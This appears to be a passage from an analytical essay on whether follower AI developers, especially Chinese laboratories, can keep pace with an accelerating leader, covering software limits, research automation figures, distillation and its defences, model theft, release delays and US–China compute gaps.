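There must be a limit to how much AI a given set of chips can support. After the leader reaches that limit, the follower keeps improving and closes the gap by reaching it L months later.

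For example, suppose software can improve at most 100-fold from its level twelve months before T. The leader reaches that limit after 10.8 months, when it is 36 times ahead. Its lead falls to 12 times after three more months and 3.4 times after five, and the follower catches up after six. If the limit is tenfold, the lead peaks at about 7 times, and if it is a millionfold, at about 250,000 times. With any such limit, the forward-looking lag is never longer than six months. Whether the follower's strategy succeeds then depends on whether the leader can gain a lasting advantage in that time, which is much easier to imagine with a 250,000-fold lead than with a sevenfold one.

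Nobody knows how far AI software can improve before it reaches a limit. Forethought puts that limit 6 to 16 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) above the software that first fully automates AI research. The range combines an estimate that training would have to become about 10,000 times more efficient to match human learning with a guess at how far software could surpass human learning. Forethought calls the remaining uncertainty massive. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, whom it lists among the sceptics, doubt that an explosion would last for more than one order of magnitude.

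Progress could also stall well before any final limit. Cunningham and colleagues describe growth spurts, in which AI quickly improves some parts of the process but not others. If two parts each use half of the compute and AI makes one a hundred times more efficient, the whole becomes only about twice as efficient. Some parts also have little room for improvement. Code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed. A follower could catch up after such a spurt, before the leader gets past the bottleneck.

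If chips limit how capable AI can become, a follower with fewer chips would face a lower limit. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that pre-training algorithms have improved by a factor of 2.5 a year at the largest scale but only 1.5 at small scale, which suggests that the best ideas need a lot of compute to work well. In an extreme version, the limit on capability is proportional to the square of training compute, however good the algorithms become. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute could then reach only a hundredth of the leader's maximum capability, and the gap would remain until the follower got more chips.

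### Forethought's forecast

Forethought simulated what would happen after full automation, which it defined as AI that could replace each human researcher at a company with 30 equally capable AI systems thinking 30 times as fast. Across many combinations of values, software progress first jumps to between 2 and 32 times its recent speed, with a median of 8. The returns r start between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and fall steadily to zero at the ceiling. Forethought had already adjusted these starting values for the shortage of compute for experiments. In the simulations, the supply of chips never grows, and nobody pauses for safety checks or legal advice.

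| Progress at the recent rate | Probability that it fits into a year | Probability that it fits into four months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years or more | about 60% | about 40% |
| 10 years or more | about 20% | about 10% |

These results depend less on an accelerating loop than one might expect. Forethought credits software with half of recent progress, so making three years of total progress in one year with a fixed supply of chips requires six years' worth of software progress. At eight times the usual speed, that takes nine months, even if the loop never accelerates. In a run with the median r of 1.2, r falls below 1 and acceleration ends after a sixth of the doublings on the way to the ceiling, which is three to nine doublings. At roughly one doubling every eleven days, that would happen within about three months, and progress would slow from then on.

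The size of the first jump therefore matters most, and the evidence for it is limited. In one survey, five researchers estimated that AI progress as a whole would become 2 to 20 times faster, with a geometric mean of 5. A thought experiment also suggests a large speedup. If a laboratory had 30 times fewer researchers and each thought 30 times more slowly, progress would presumably slow greatly, so the reverse should speed it up a lot. But the two cases are not symmetrical, because cutting staff would leave chips idle, while adding staff would make chips scarce.

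For a follower, the jump alone could make following fail. Forethought assumes that software efficiency has recently been doubling every three months, so a six-month lead is a fourfold gap. If the leader automates its research six months before the follower and works eight times as fast in that time, it doubles its efficiency 16 times, and the gap grows to a factor of about 65,000. That would not make its AI 65,000 times as intelligent. Forethought cites a guess by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that a millionfold increase in effective compute might correspond to a thousand times as many copies, thinking four times as fast and significantly more capable. Still, a lead of that size would be hard to compare with any in software today.

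Forethought has little confidence in the specific numbers and calls the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation. The forecast also assumes full automation and does not estimate when or whether it will happen. In 2025, METR asked forecasters about a different event, a tripling in the growth rate of effective compute by 2029. The median probability was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction). CSET's *When AI Builds AI* reports that participants at its July 2025 expert workshop disagreed about how likely a dramatic acceleration was, and that some saw AI in research as just an extension of existing software tools.

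### How far automation has got

In September 2026, Anthropic published a measurement of AI's role in its own research. Its scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part in a task, to AL5, where AI works with no human involvement. At AL4, which Anthropic describes as AI leading the work, AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic's model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. AI at least collaborated with people in more than 90% of the work, and none of the work was fully autonomous.

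凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that Anthropic compiled about 15,000 tasks from its work records and internal messages in July. Claude then investigated how staff carried them out, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the ratings, which is an obvious weakness of the method. More importantly for a follower, the index measures who does the work, not how much faster it gets done. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. This is an example of Amdahl's law: if writing code takes half of a project's time and becomes instantaneous, the project still takes half as long as before.

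OpenAI announced in the same month that it had built an automated research intern, which its *Research acceleration* (2026) defines as a system that can handle clearly specified research jobs under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, agents (AI systems that work through tasks on their own) were doing 3.1 eight-hour workdays in OpenAI's research organisation for every workday by a person. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this ratio shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention, and agents did very little high-level planning. OpenAI expects the overall pace of research to rise less than these figures, partly because compute is limited.

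In August the company restricted its new best model, Astra, to more secure research environments because early evidence suggested that it might have critical hacking abilities. Within a week, the compute for one kind of training on models of Astra's class fell by 59%, but other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. A leader may therefore lose less research time to a safety restriction than a follower would hope.

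Researchers disagree about how much all this speeds up progress. Staff at Anthropic estimated that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Anthropic judged that doubling the overall pace of progress this way would take an uplift roughly ten times larger. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this and guesses that the pace would double if staff worked about five times as fast. If the pace of progress grows as a fixed power of the speed of labour, a true fourfold uplift would make progress about 30% faster on Anthropic's figure and about 80% faster on Redwood's. The post also doubts that the uplift was fourfold. Surveys of this kind are weak evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff when it concluded in February that its models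 could not easily replace entry-level researchers.

METR ran a more direct test based on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. In the contest, 82 successive improvements had made training 33 times faster. Two of the main contributors and an AI model estimated that each further 1% of speed would take a person about 16 hours of work, though METR considers this very uncertain. Six AI models, each with a budget of up to $10,000, then tried to improve on an already highly optimised version. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, they made only small contributions. The contest is a hard test because the easy gains have already been made, which also makes it a fair illustration of b, the rate at which ideas become harder to find.

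Cunningham and colleagues estimate from the available figures whether the loop can already sustain itself. They measure capability in points on Epoch's index, where a doubling of algorithmic efficiency is worth about 4.5 points. If r is 1, research effort must also double over those 4.5 points for the loop to sustain itself, or grow about 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when the benefit of AI for engineers was not clearly above zero. Even if researchers are now four times as productive, their productivity has grown only about 9% per point. At that rate, effort grows by half over 4.5 points instead of doubling, so the loop cannot yet sustain itself.

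The staff survey probably overstates the gain, and labour is only one input to research, so the true figure may be even lower. But an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. If productivity doubled over the last four points, the current gain is 17% per point, which is above the threshold. If algorithmic efficiency had been improving tenfold a year instead of threefold, the threshold would fall to about 7%, so a 9% gain would be enough. In a METR note (2026), two of the paper's economists call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. Chan and colleagues agree that the gains so far fall short, but think newer systems are probably approaching the threshold.

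If AI progress accelerates, it may do so in a few areas first. AI improves fastest at tasks where a computer can quickly check the answer, such as coding, mathematics and making algorithms more efficient. Cunningham and colleagues think progress is more likely to accelerate on these tasks in the near term than across the whole economy. A leader could then pull far ahead in software while its follower kept up in robotics and manufacturing. That would suit a follower that wants to sell cheap machines, but worry one that has to protect its computer networks from the leader.

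## How followers copy, and when copying is too slow

A follower can keep up with an accelerating leader only if most of its lag shrinks when research speeds up. The easiest way to estimate T, the part that does not shrink, is to trace one model from the day the leader finishes training it to the day the follower releases an equivalent. The leader uses the model internally before releasing it. The follower works out how to match it, then trains and releases its own.

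### The stages of a copy

Leaders have their best models before anyone else can use them. In a December 2026 article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, the author points out that Anthropic and OpenAI often hold their most capable models internally for months, while Chinese laboratories tend to rush theirs out. Epoch estimates that Chinese models trail by about seven months, but it counts from public releases, so the author adds two months. The size of that addition is one person's judgement, but adding something is clearly right. Better AI could speed up the safety tests that fill part of this time, but it would not otherwise shorten the wait, because the leader decides when to release. Competition does shorten the wait, because if two American companies have equally good models, the follower needs only one of them to release.

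Anson Ho's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (Epoch AI, 2026) describes most of the ways the follower can learn from the model once it is out. Researchers gossip, change employers and reconstruct methods from public information. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, even though little about it was public. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several other developers followed within months, some using several times less compute.

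Followers also buy training material. Frontier laboratories pay a premium for the newest datasets and reinforcement learning environments (practice tasks with automatic grading). Vendors often sell the same material more widely some months later at a much lower price. Finally, a follower can distil the leader's model.

AI can speed up much of this work, such as reading papers, writing code and cleaning data. But Ho notes that MiniMax and another Chinese developer, Zhipu, still spend much more on compute for experiments than for final training runs. Copying evidently still requires many experiments, which need chips. AI would not make vendors resell their data sooner either, although a follower with good enough models could build its own practice tasks instead of waiting.

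Training adds a further delay. Ho gives the example of a follower that understands the leader's new methods as soon as the model comes out. It still has to start a new training run, which takes perhaps three months, while the leader keeps improving. If the leader's doubling time were one month, it would improve eightfold by the end of the run.

A follower with a sixteenth of the leader's chips would need four years to repeat a three-month training run, so it has to rely on smaller models and better methods. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek trained R1, its answer to o1, with about a tenth of the compute used for o1, though the figure for o1 is a speculative guess. Better algorithms can therefore shorten a run, and they would improve quickly in a takeoff. But because the leader keeps advancing, a follower will probably use the savings to train a more capable model instead of finishing earlier.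 The quickest option for both follower and leader is post-training alone.

Chinese equivalents arrive roughly four to six months after the American originals, according to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*. If training takes three of those months, one to three remain for everything else. This split is rough, because a developer can prepare data for one stage while working on another.

| Stage | Rough length today | Would faster AI shorten it? |
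|---|---|---|
| Leader uses the model before releasing it | 2 months | Hardly, and the leader may lengthen it |
| Follower learns methods and prepares data | 1 to 3 months | Mostly, except for experiments that need chips and data that vendors resell late |
| Follower trains its model | 3 months | Only if the follower settles for a smaller run |
| Follower releases its model | Short | There is little left to save |

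The two stages that are hard to shorten take about five months together. Copying is too slow when the frontier doubles in less time than that, because the follower's new model is more than one doubling behind when it comes out, even if the follower learned everything else instantly.

By this strict test copying is already too slow, since METR's time horizon doubles in about four months. Followers still do good business because many buyers are happy with a model that handles somewhat shorter tasks at a much lower price. So a follower should ask how large a gap it can live with. If it can tolerate a gap of G, copying fails once

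D < T / log₂ G.

With T at five months, a follower that can tolerate a fourfold gap fails when the doubling time drops below 2.5 months, and one that can tolerate an eightfold gap fails below 1.7 months. If a follower uses a one-month post-training run instead of a three-month one, T falls to three months and the fourfold limit drops to 1.5 months. These limits are lenient because they count only the fixed stages.

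### What distillation is worth

Distillation saves compute because it spares the follower much of the trial and error. American developers have no better models to learn from, so they increasingly set their models problems and let them experiment until they find solutions, which uses a lot of compute. A follower can train on those solutions. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* gives an example from within DeepSeek, which trained a small model on 800,000 examples written by its most powerful model. The small model's score on a well-known mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%.

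Most commentators who want a figure in months use one from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. IFP starts with compute, of which the leading American laboratories have access to about 16 times as much as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad. Based on past gains from compute, that advantage alone should put the Americans about 13 months ahead. IFP then uses the scarce evidence on distillation, such as DeepSeek's experiments with R1, to estimate that copying recovers about 6.5 of those months.

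Sixteen is four doublings, so on these figures each doubling of compute is worth 3.25 months, and distillation is worth two doublings. That is why 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* compares distillation to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.

The 13-month figure is roughly consistent with other estimates. A 16-fold gain in 13 months is nearly 13-fold a year. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the estimate Cunningham and colleagues used, compute would have to grow a little over fourfold a year to supply the rest, which is plausible. But this kind of calculation assumes the follower already has the leader's current algorithms and lacks only chips. Ho sees no reason to expect laboratories with little compute to innovate faster, and thinks they are more likely to innovate more slowly. A follower cut off from American methods as well as American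 outputs would trail by more than 13 months.

IFP's earlier paper, *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, August 2026), put the compute advantage at tenfold and the existing lead at eight months. It estimated that stopping distillation could extend the lead by about seven months, based on an unnamed source in the American industry. The August estimate was therefore a 15-month lead without distillation and with a tenfold advantage, while the later estimate is 13 months with a 16-fold advantage. That is 4.5 months per doubling of compute in the first case and 3.25 in the second. An error of a few months in either direction would not be surprising.

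How much distillation recovers is even less certain because it depends on the test. Ho examined versions of Qwen2.5, a family of smaller models from Alibaba, that DeepSeek had trained using R1. Distillation was equivalent to a several-fold increase in pre-training compute on a set of difficult science questions, and to at least a hundredfold increase on a mathematics test. From a broader range of evidence, he tentatively concludes that distillation reduces the compute needed several-fold. This fits IFP's factor of four, but the two estimates rest partly on the same experiments. He also warns that distilled models may do better on popular tests than in general use.

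Larger copies also tend to perform better. R1 has 37 billion active parameters (the adjustable numbers a model uses for each word it produces) and scored 79.8% on AIME, a competition mathematics exam. The Qwen copies scored 72.6% with 32 billion parameters, 55.5% with 7 billion and 28.9% with 1.5 billion. Fist and colleagues conclude that a shortage of chips also reduces what a follower gains from distillation, since it can't support a model large enough to absorb the teacher's abilities. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an association of AI companies, lists two limits on distillation that include the compute available for training the copy and the number of outputs the copier can obtain. If so, the 6.5-month value of distillation isn't constant and would fall as the leader's models grew.

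IFP's remainder of 6.5 months is close to the seven-month lag that Epoch measures, which is reassuring but leaves hardly any room for other ways of following. According to ChinaTalk, these other ways should also help, because a developer that waits for prices to fall can get the same datasets more cheaply, and because people steal or pick up ideas. If the real lag is nine months once models held back before release are included, and distillation shortens it by 6.5 months, the lag without distillation would be 15.5 months.

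Some researchers think all these figures are too high. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (June 2026) accepts that outputs from frontier models give a new model a very efficient start in reasoning, but denies that they are the main source of Chinese progress or that progress would stop without them. Kyle Chan testified to a congressional committee in April 2026 that distillation improves models only to a limited extent. Nathan Lambert says its value keeps changing in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* He argues that Claude's ability to carry out long tasks on a computer made it an unusually good teacher early in 2026, but that this advantage would fade as other models caught up, as had already happened in mathematics.

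The lag's stability does not show whether followers rely on copying. America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* argues that a steady lag of a few months looks more like a repeated cycle of distilling and releasing than like independent invention. Ho guesses that the lag is stable because the ratio of American to Chinese compute has not changed much. Both explanations predict a constant lag while conditions stay the same.

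In the autumn of 2026, American companies tightened their defences against distillation, and at about the same time the American government tightened the rules on renting chips abroad. Zhipu reportedly postponed releases because it had less access to advanced chips, and Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites an estimate that the lag could grow to nine months. If it does, nobody will be able to tell how much each measure contributed.

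Even if IFP is right about today, its 6.5 months would not carry over to a takeoff. A follower that relies on its own chips lags by four doublings, which take less time when progress speeds up, provided the follower keeps up with the leader's algorithms. That lag is 13 months at 3.25 months per doubling and four months at one month per doubling. But a follower that copies released models still has a fixed five-month delay, so once the doubling time falls below about 1.25 months, copying would leave it further behind than relying on its own chips. This comparison is too favorable to the independent follower, which would struggle to keep up with the algorithms on so few chips. Still, distillation becomes less valuable as progress speeds up, and at some point it no longer helps a follower that depends on it.

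### Defences against copying

Developers also distil their own models to make smaller ones, and some sell tools for customers to do the same. Fudan University's *America's “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) describes distillation as a widely accepted industry technique that American companies have recast as theft. Toner (2026) told the United States Senate that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all regard it as a breach of their terms of service when rivals use distillation to compete with them. The most detailed complaint she described came from Anthropic, which attributed over 16 million interactions, through more than 24,000 accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. By September 2026, Anthropic had reported that five Chinese firms collected more than 180 million messages in five months, and that Alibaba collected most of them.

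Leaders now hide the full reasoning of their models, watch for suspicious patterns of use and charge for requests that their systems refuse. Anthropic's early evidence suggests that its measures cut the data that copiers collect by 90% to 99%, at a cost of perhaps 5% to 7% of its revenue. OpenAI found that its own testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% of attempts to under 1%.

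How much a 99% cut hinders copiers depends heavily on how much data they need. Such a cut would leave 1.8 million of 180 million messages. Ho estimates that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from its roughly 13 million interactions with Claude, so 1.8 million messages might contain some 14 billion tokens. He also reports that about 4 billion tokens were enough to distil R1. On those numbers, even the remaining 1% would be worth having if it were as useful for training as before. Without the reasoning it is presumably less useful, and matching a frontier model on all tasks takes far more data than matching R1 on a few tests. Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around its safeguards, and ChinaTalk's author doubts that they will hold without drastic limits on access.

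The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), another Washington think tank, points out that the gains from copying also spread from one Chinese developer to the rest. When a company that has distilled an American model publishes its own for anyone to download, other developers can learn from it without contacting the American company. A leader's defences therefore have to hold against the most successful copier.

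Some Chinese developers do not want to rely on copying. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, barred the company's AI division from distilling other companies' models. According to a Chinese news report that AI Under Heaven cites, he did so because he believed that copying Claude could at best keep closing the gap and would hardly ever take ByteDance past it. According to another report, he wanted to avoid angering the White House. His argument about overtaking is sound, and Ho sees the same limitation. Of the ways to make up for a lack of compute, only inventing better methods than the leader's can put a follower in front. A fast follower does not need to be in front, but it needs to be able to invent its own methods if the leader withdraws its models.

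### Skipping the steps in between

Parker Whitfill, one of the economists whose estimates of r appear in the previous section, has objected to the idea that self-improvement secures the leader's position. If OpenAI's GPT-6 builds GPT-7, which builds GPT-8, a follower could use GPT-8 to build GPT-9 and take the lead without having paid for GPT-7 or GPT-8.

If AI does the research, a follower with access to the leader's newest model has the leader's best researcher without having produced the earlier generations, just as a firm can hire an experienced engineer without having paid for the engineer's schooling. The follower skips the learning stage, which would otherwise grow as the leader's discoveries piled up. Every release also passes the leader's advantage on to followers, which undermines the idea that each generation multiplies that advantage.

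But the follower would be ahead only if the leader stopped at GPT-8. The leader has GPT-8 first, by two months on ChinaTalk's estimate, and has more chips to train GPT-9 on, so it would at least start GPT-9 earlier and finish sooner. Whitfill's follower therefore stays close at low cost. That is all a fast follower wants, so the objection would still matter a great deal if the leader kept selling its best model.

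The leader does not have to do that. It could use its best models internally and release only weaker models, models that are very capable in one narrow field, or the things its models produce. It could also limit how much each customer uses. By the estimate quoted earlier, OpenAI's chips could run the equivalent of about 20 million AI researchers. If a leader put a million of them to work on its own research and sold a rival the labour of a thousand, the rival would gain only a thousandth as much labour.

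Leaders did some of this in 2026, though mostly for safety reasons. ASIS, an association of security professionals, reported that Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview. Fist and colleagues describe Project Glasswing as a programme that uses such models to find and repair software flaws before attackers have similar tools, and mention that the American government gets 30 days of early access to new models. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September but reserved its full hacking abilities for a small group of testers, Axios reported. In October, according to The Next Web, OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers by a model it had not released. Other developers can read the proofs but cannot use the model on their own problems.

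These cases weaken Whitfill's objection but do not refute it. Restricting a model's hacking abilities does not stop a customer from using it to write training code, and two of the three models were still available to someone outside the company. Leaders also still need the revenue from sales. But if using its best model for internal research became worth more than selling it, a leader would have a commercial reason to withhold it, as well as any safety reason. Followers would most need access under those same conditions.

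Withholding Mythos Preview may already have lengthened the time followers need to match it. scaling01 forecast a lag of 8.6 to 11 months, compared with the four to six months that AI Under Heaven gives for ordinary releases. The difference could also come from the size of Anthropic's advance, since larger advances take longer to match even when everyone can use the model.

### Theft

Theft could end a follower's lag suddenly, as Aschenbrenner warned, because it skips almost every stage of copying. Anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers set by training, can run the model without waiting for a release, collecting outputs or training anything. Fist and colleagues say that AI companies can't currently prevent a well-resourced state from taking the weights. They expect foreign governments to make stealing them a priority if an American company trains a model that can fully automate AI research.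 Withholding a model from customers would not protect it from theft, and could make theft more attractive by closing off other ways to copy it.

Developers could protect model weights better. The research organisation RAND has defined five levels of security for them, and no commercial AI data centre comes close to the highest. RAND estimates that a small, secure data centre for running models would cost $37 million to $50 million to build as a proof of concept. This is tiny compared with what leaders spend on chips, but stricter security also slows down the staff who work under it.

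A follower that stole the model would still run it on its own chips. With a sixteenth of the leader's compute, it would progress more slowly, and the lag would grow again from near zero. To keep pace, it would need to steal again or get more chips.

### When the leader slows down

All the stages so far assume that the leader keeps developing and releasing as fast as it can. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that democracies should slow the development of AI, but by no more than their lead over China, or Chinese projects will pull ahead. He therefore wants to make the lead as large as possible first. On this view, each month that export controls or defences against distillation delay China would give American companies another month to be careful. Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in keeping rivals from copying its models,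 has claimed in a separate paper that closing the loopholes in chip controls and stopping distillation could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. IFP's 13 months would fit at the lower end of that range.

In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how large the lead would have to be, and nobody could tell her. She thinks the implicit answer is always "larger". A second problem with Amodei's reasoning is that it treats the follower's speed as independent of the leader's. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) divide Chinese capability into a part that comes from domestic chips, talent and data, and a part that comes from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation, purchased training environments, espionage and the use of American models. They say the decision whether to slow down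 should depend on how large the gap would be if the leader slowed down.

Suppose the leader stops developing but keeps selling its best model. IFP's figures suggest that a follower that copies would match that model after about 6.5 months. By Amodei's reasoning, the follower then takes the lead. But it would have nothing newer to copy, and its own chips alone would not have brought it to that level until month 13, so it might stay roughly level with the leader for months before passing it. In that case, the leader could survive a pause of up to about a year, although it would have lost its lead about halfway through.

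A year is probably an overestimate. A follower that has matched the leader can use its new model for research, and the better AI gets at research, the sooner the follower would overtake the leader. It could also save the compute it no longer needs to catch up. But the follower would probably slow down as it closed the gap, so a pause would hurt the leader less than Amodei's arithmetic implies.

A slowdown can be partial. ChinaTalk's author considers a rule that limits how much compute companies may use for development or how much research they may automate, and expects the United States would lose part of its lead but not all of it. The loss is only partial because, under IFP's conversion, a developer that gives up half its compute loses one doubling, or 3.25 months, and one that gives up three-quarters loses 6.5 months. The conversion assumes that progress depends on compute in the same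 way throughout, which might not hold if the lost compute had been running automated researchers.

The other policy is to keep developing at full speed but release later. If the leader holds each model back for an extra six months, the follower starts copying six months later. By IFP's estimate, its lag behind the leader's internal models then grows from 6.5 months to almost the 13 months it would have if it did not copy at all. At a doubling time of four months, six more months of lag multiply the capability gap by 2.8. American customers get each model six months later and Chinese companies match it six months later, so the best models on sale in the two countries stay about as far apart as before. ChinaTalk's author concludes that delays would probably sustain the real lead and might widen it. A pause by the leader helps the follower, while a delayed release leaves it further behind, even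 though the two look much the same from outside.

Once copying no longer helps the follower, further delay loses the leader sales without slowing the follower down. Delay also works only if every leading company takes part, because the follower can copy whichever comparable model appears first, though a government could require them all to do so. Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon’s AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, proposes that the Pentagon place liaison staff inside AI companies and, when they spot a breakthrough, agree a period of exclusive access before the public release. That would give the American armed forces time to use a model before rivals could copy it, and so lengthen the wait at the start of the follower's cycle.

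## When a shortage of computing power cannot be made up in time

However a follower copies, it has to run the result on chips it owns or rents. A chip shortage was already a handicap when people did the research, and it becomes a bigger one when AI does.

If a leader has 16 times as much compute as its follower, and their human researchers are equally numerous and equally good, the leader's research effort is 16^(1−α) times the follower's under Forethought's formula, in which effort is labour^α × compute^(1−α). That is 4 times if labour and compute count equally, and about 6 times if labour counts for a third. Once AI does the research, the number of researchers each side has also depends on its chips. The leader then has 16 times as many researchers and 16 times as much compute for experiments, so its effort is 16 times the follower's whatever α is. If OpenAI could run 20 million AI researchers,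 as Chan and colleagues estimate, a follower with equally good software and a sixteenth of the chips could run 1.25 million.

The need for chips to run experiments may prevent a software intelligence explosion, but it does not help the follower keep up, because the follower has fewer chips for experiments too. The follower benefits more from the fact that larger research efforts duplicate more work. If the exponent a is 0.7, 16 times the effort produces discoveries only about 7 times as fast, and the follower can borrow some of them. But the follower also has to train its models and serve its customers on the same chips it uses for experiments.

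### How long parity takes

Suppose that the leader has R times as much compute as the follower, and that each year the leader's compute grows by a factor of l and the follower's by a factor of f. After t years the gap is R × (l/f)^t. It reaches 1, which is parity, when

t = ln R / (ln f − ln l).

If R is 16, f is 4 and l is 3, this is 2.77 divided by 0.288, or about 9.6 years, so the follower would have to quadruple its compute every year for almost a decade. If f equals l, the gap stays at 16 however fast both sides build, and if f is smaller than l, the gap widens.

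If a follower can tolerate a gap of G, R/G replaces R in the formula, so narrowing the gap from 16-fold to fourfold would take 4.8 years at the same growth rates.

A compute gap is unrecoverable if the recovery time is longer than the time left before takeoff ends. The follower can then no longer catch up by building more compute, though it might still do so by stealing a model or finding better algorithms. Rearranging the formula shows how fast it would have to build: f = l × R^(1/t). The table gives f for a leader that triples its compute every year, which is close to the recent pace. Global AI compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

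| Time to parity | Yearly growth needed, gap of 16 | Yearly growth needed, gap of 7 | Yearly growth needed, gap of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 768 times | 147 times | 12 times |
| 1 year | 48 times | 21 times | 6 times |
| 2 years | 12 times | 7.9 times | 4.2 times |
| 5 years | 5.2 times | 4.4 times | 3.4 times |
| 10 years | 4.0 times | 3.6 times | 3.2 times |

At a yearly factor of 768, the follower would have to multiply its compute by 28 in six months. Over ten years, it would only have to grow its compute a third faster than the leader each year. Whether the follower can close a given gap therefore depends far more on how long takeoff lasts than on the exact value of R.

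### How large the gap is

Estimates of R for the United States and China range from about 5 to 16, mostly because they count different things. IFP's estimate of 16 compares the leading laboratories on each side. 80,000 Hours applies that figure to the two countries as a whole, for which it is probably too high. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips China made itself, a sevenfold gap as of October 2026. AI Futures Project put the shares at 75% and 15% in 2024, a fivefold gap.

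China's absolute stock of computing power is harder to estimate. Analysts usually measure it in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (first shipped in 2022) that would provide the same computing power. Two ChinaTalk articles, both titled *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, independently estimate about 2.8 million, one from the supply of chips and the other from what Chinese models need. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because both estimates are uncertain. The demand-side estimate multiplies a minimum of 558,000 by five, assuming the whole fleet runs at 20% of capacity; at 40%, it would be 1.4 million. The supply-side estimate is meant to be accurate only within an order of magnitude.

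The compute gap between laboratories can be larger than the gap between countries because American compute is more concentrated. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* cites an estimate that OpenAI alone has about as much compute as the entire Chinese AI industry. The compute that matters in a takeoff is that of the projects that automate research, so 16 is the better figure unless China pools its chips.

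### Where the follower's chips come from

China makes far less new compute than its existing stock would suggest. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the leading Chinese chip designer, will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. Nvidia will ship 5.9 million chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s, or about 26 times as much compute. When the world's compute grows 3.3-fold a year, roughly 70% of it is less than a year old, so the gap in stock soon approaches the gap in new supply. If China depended on Huawei alone, R would rise from 7 towards 26.

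Huawei's main constraint at present is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of fast memory that keep an AI chip's processors supplied with data. China makes little of it. Epoch estimates that only 240,000 of this year's 1.5 million chips use Chinese-made HBM. Half use slower memory, and the rest use foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled. If Huawei had only Chinese HBM, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

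Epoch expects China to narrow the gap in usable HBM from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. But over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in compute per gigabyte of memory grows from nearly threefold to ninefold. Multiplying the two gives a total compute gap of a little over 200-fold in 2026 and about 100-fold in 2028. If that gap kept halving every two years, Huawei would reach parity around 2041.

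Making more silicon would not solve the shortage. SemiAnalysis' 2025 *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimates that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, would have advanced capacity of 45,000 wafers a month by the end of that year, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. All of that capacity could yield tens of millions of AI processors a year if China had enough memory for them, but it grows by only a third a year. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's chip production by 2027 would leave it below half of Nvidia's output.

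Chip factories take years to build. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC began its first factory in Arizona in 2021 and reached mass production there in late 2024, even though every supplier was willing to help. A Chinese factory cannot buy the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the finest circuits, because only the Dutch firm ASML makes them and the Dutch and American governments block their sale to China. Epoch expects no Chinese equivalent until after 2030. Until then, the Chinese manufacturer SMIC can at best make chips with about half of TSMC's transistor density. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) also cites reported yields, the share of chips that work, of below 50% at SMIC and 90% at TSMC.

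Data centres go up much faster. In 2024, Elon Musk's company xAI filled a disused factory in Memphis with 100,000 Nvidia chips in about four months. But a data centre's usefulness depends on the chips in it. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia holds about 81,000 H100-equivalents and should reach 141,000 by early 2028, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). That increase, spread over more than a year, equals about one day of Nvidia's 2026 output.

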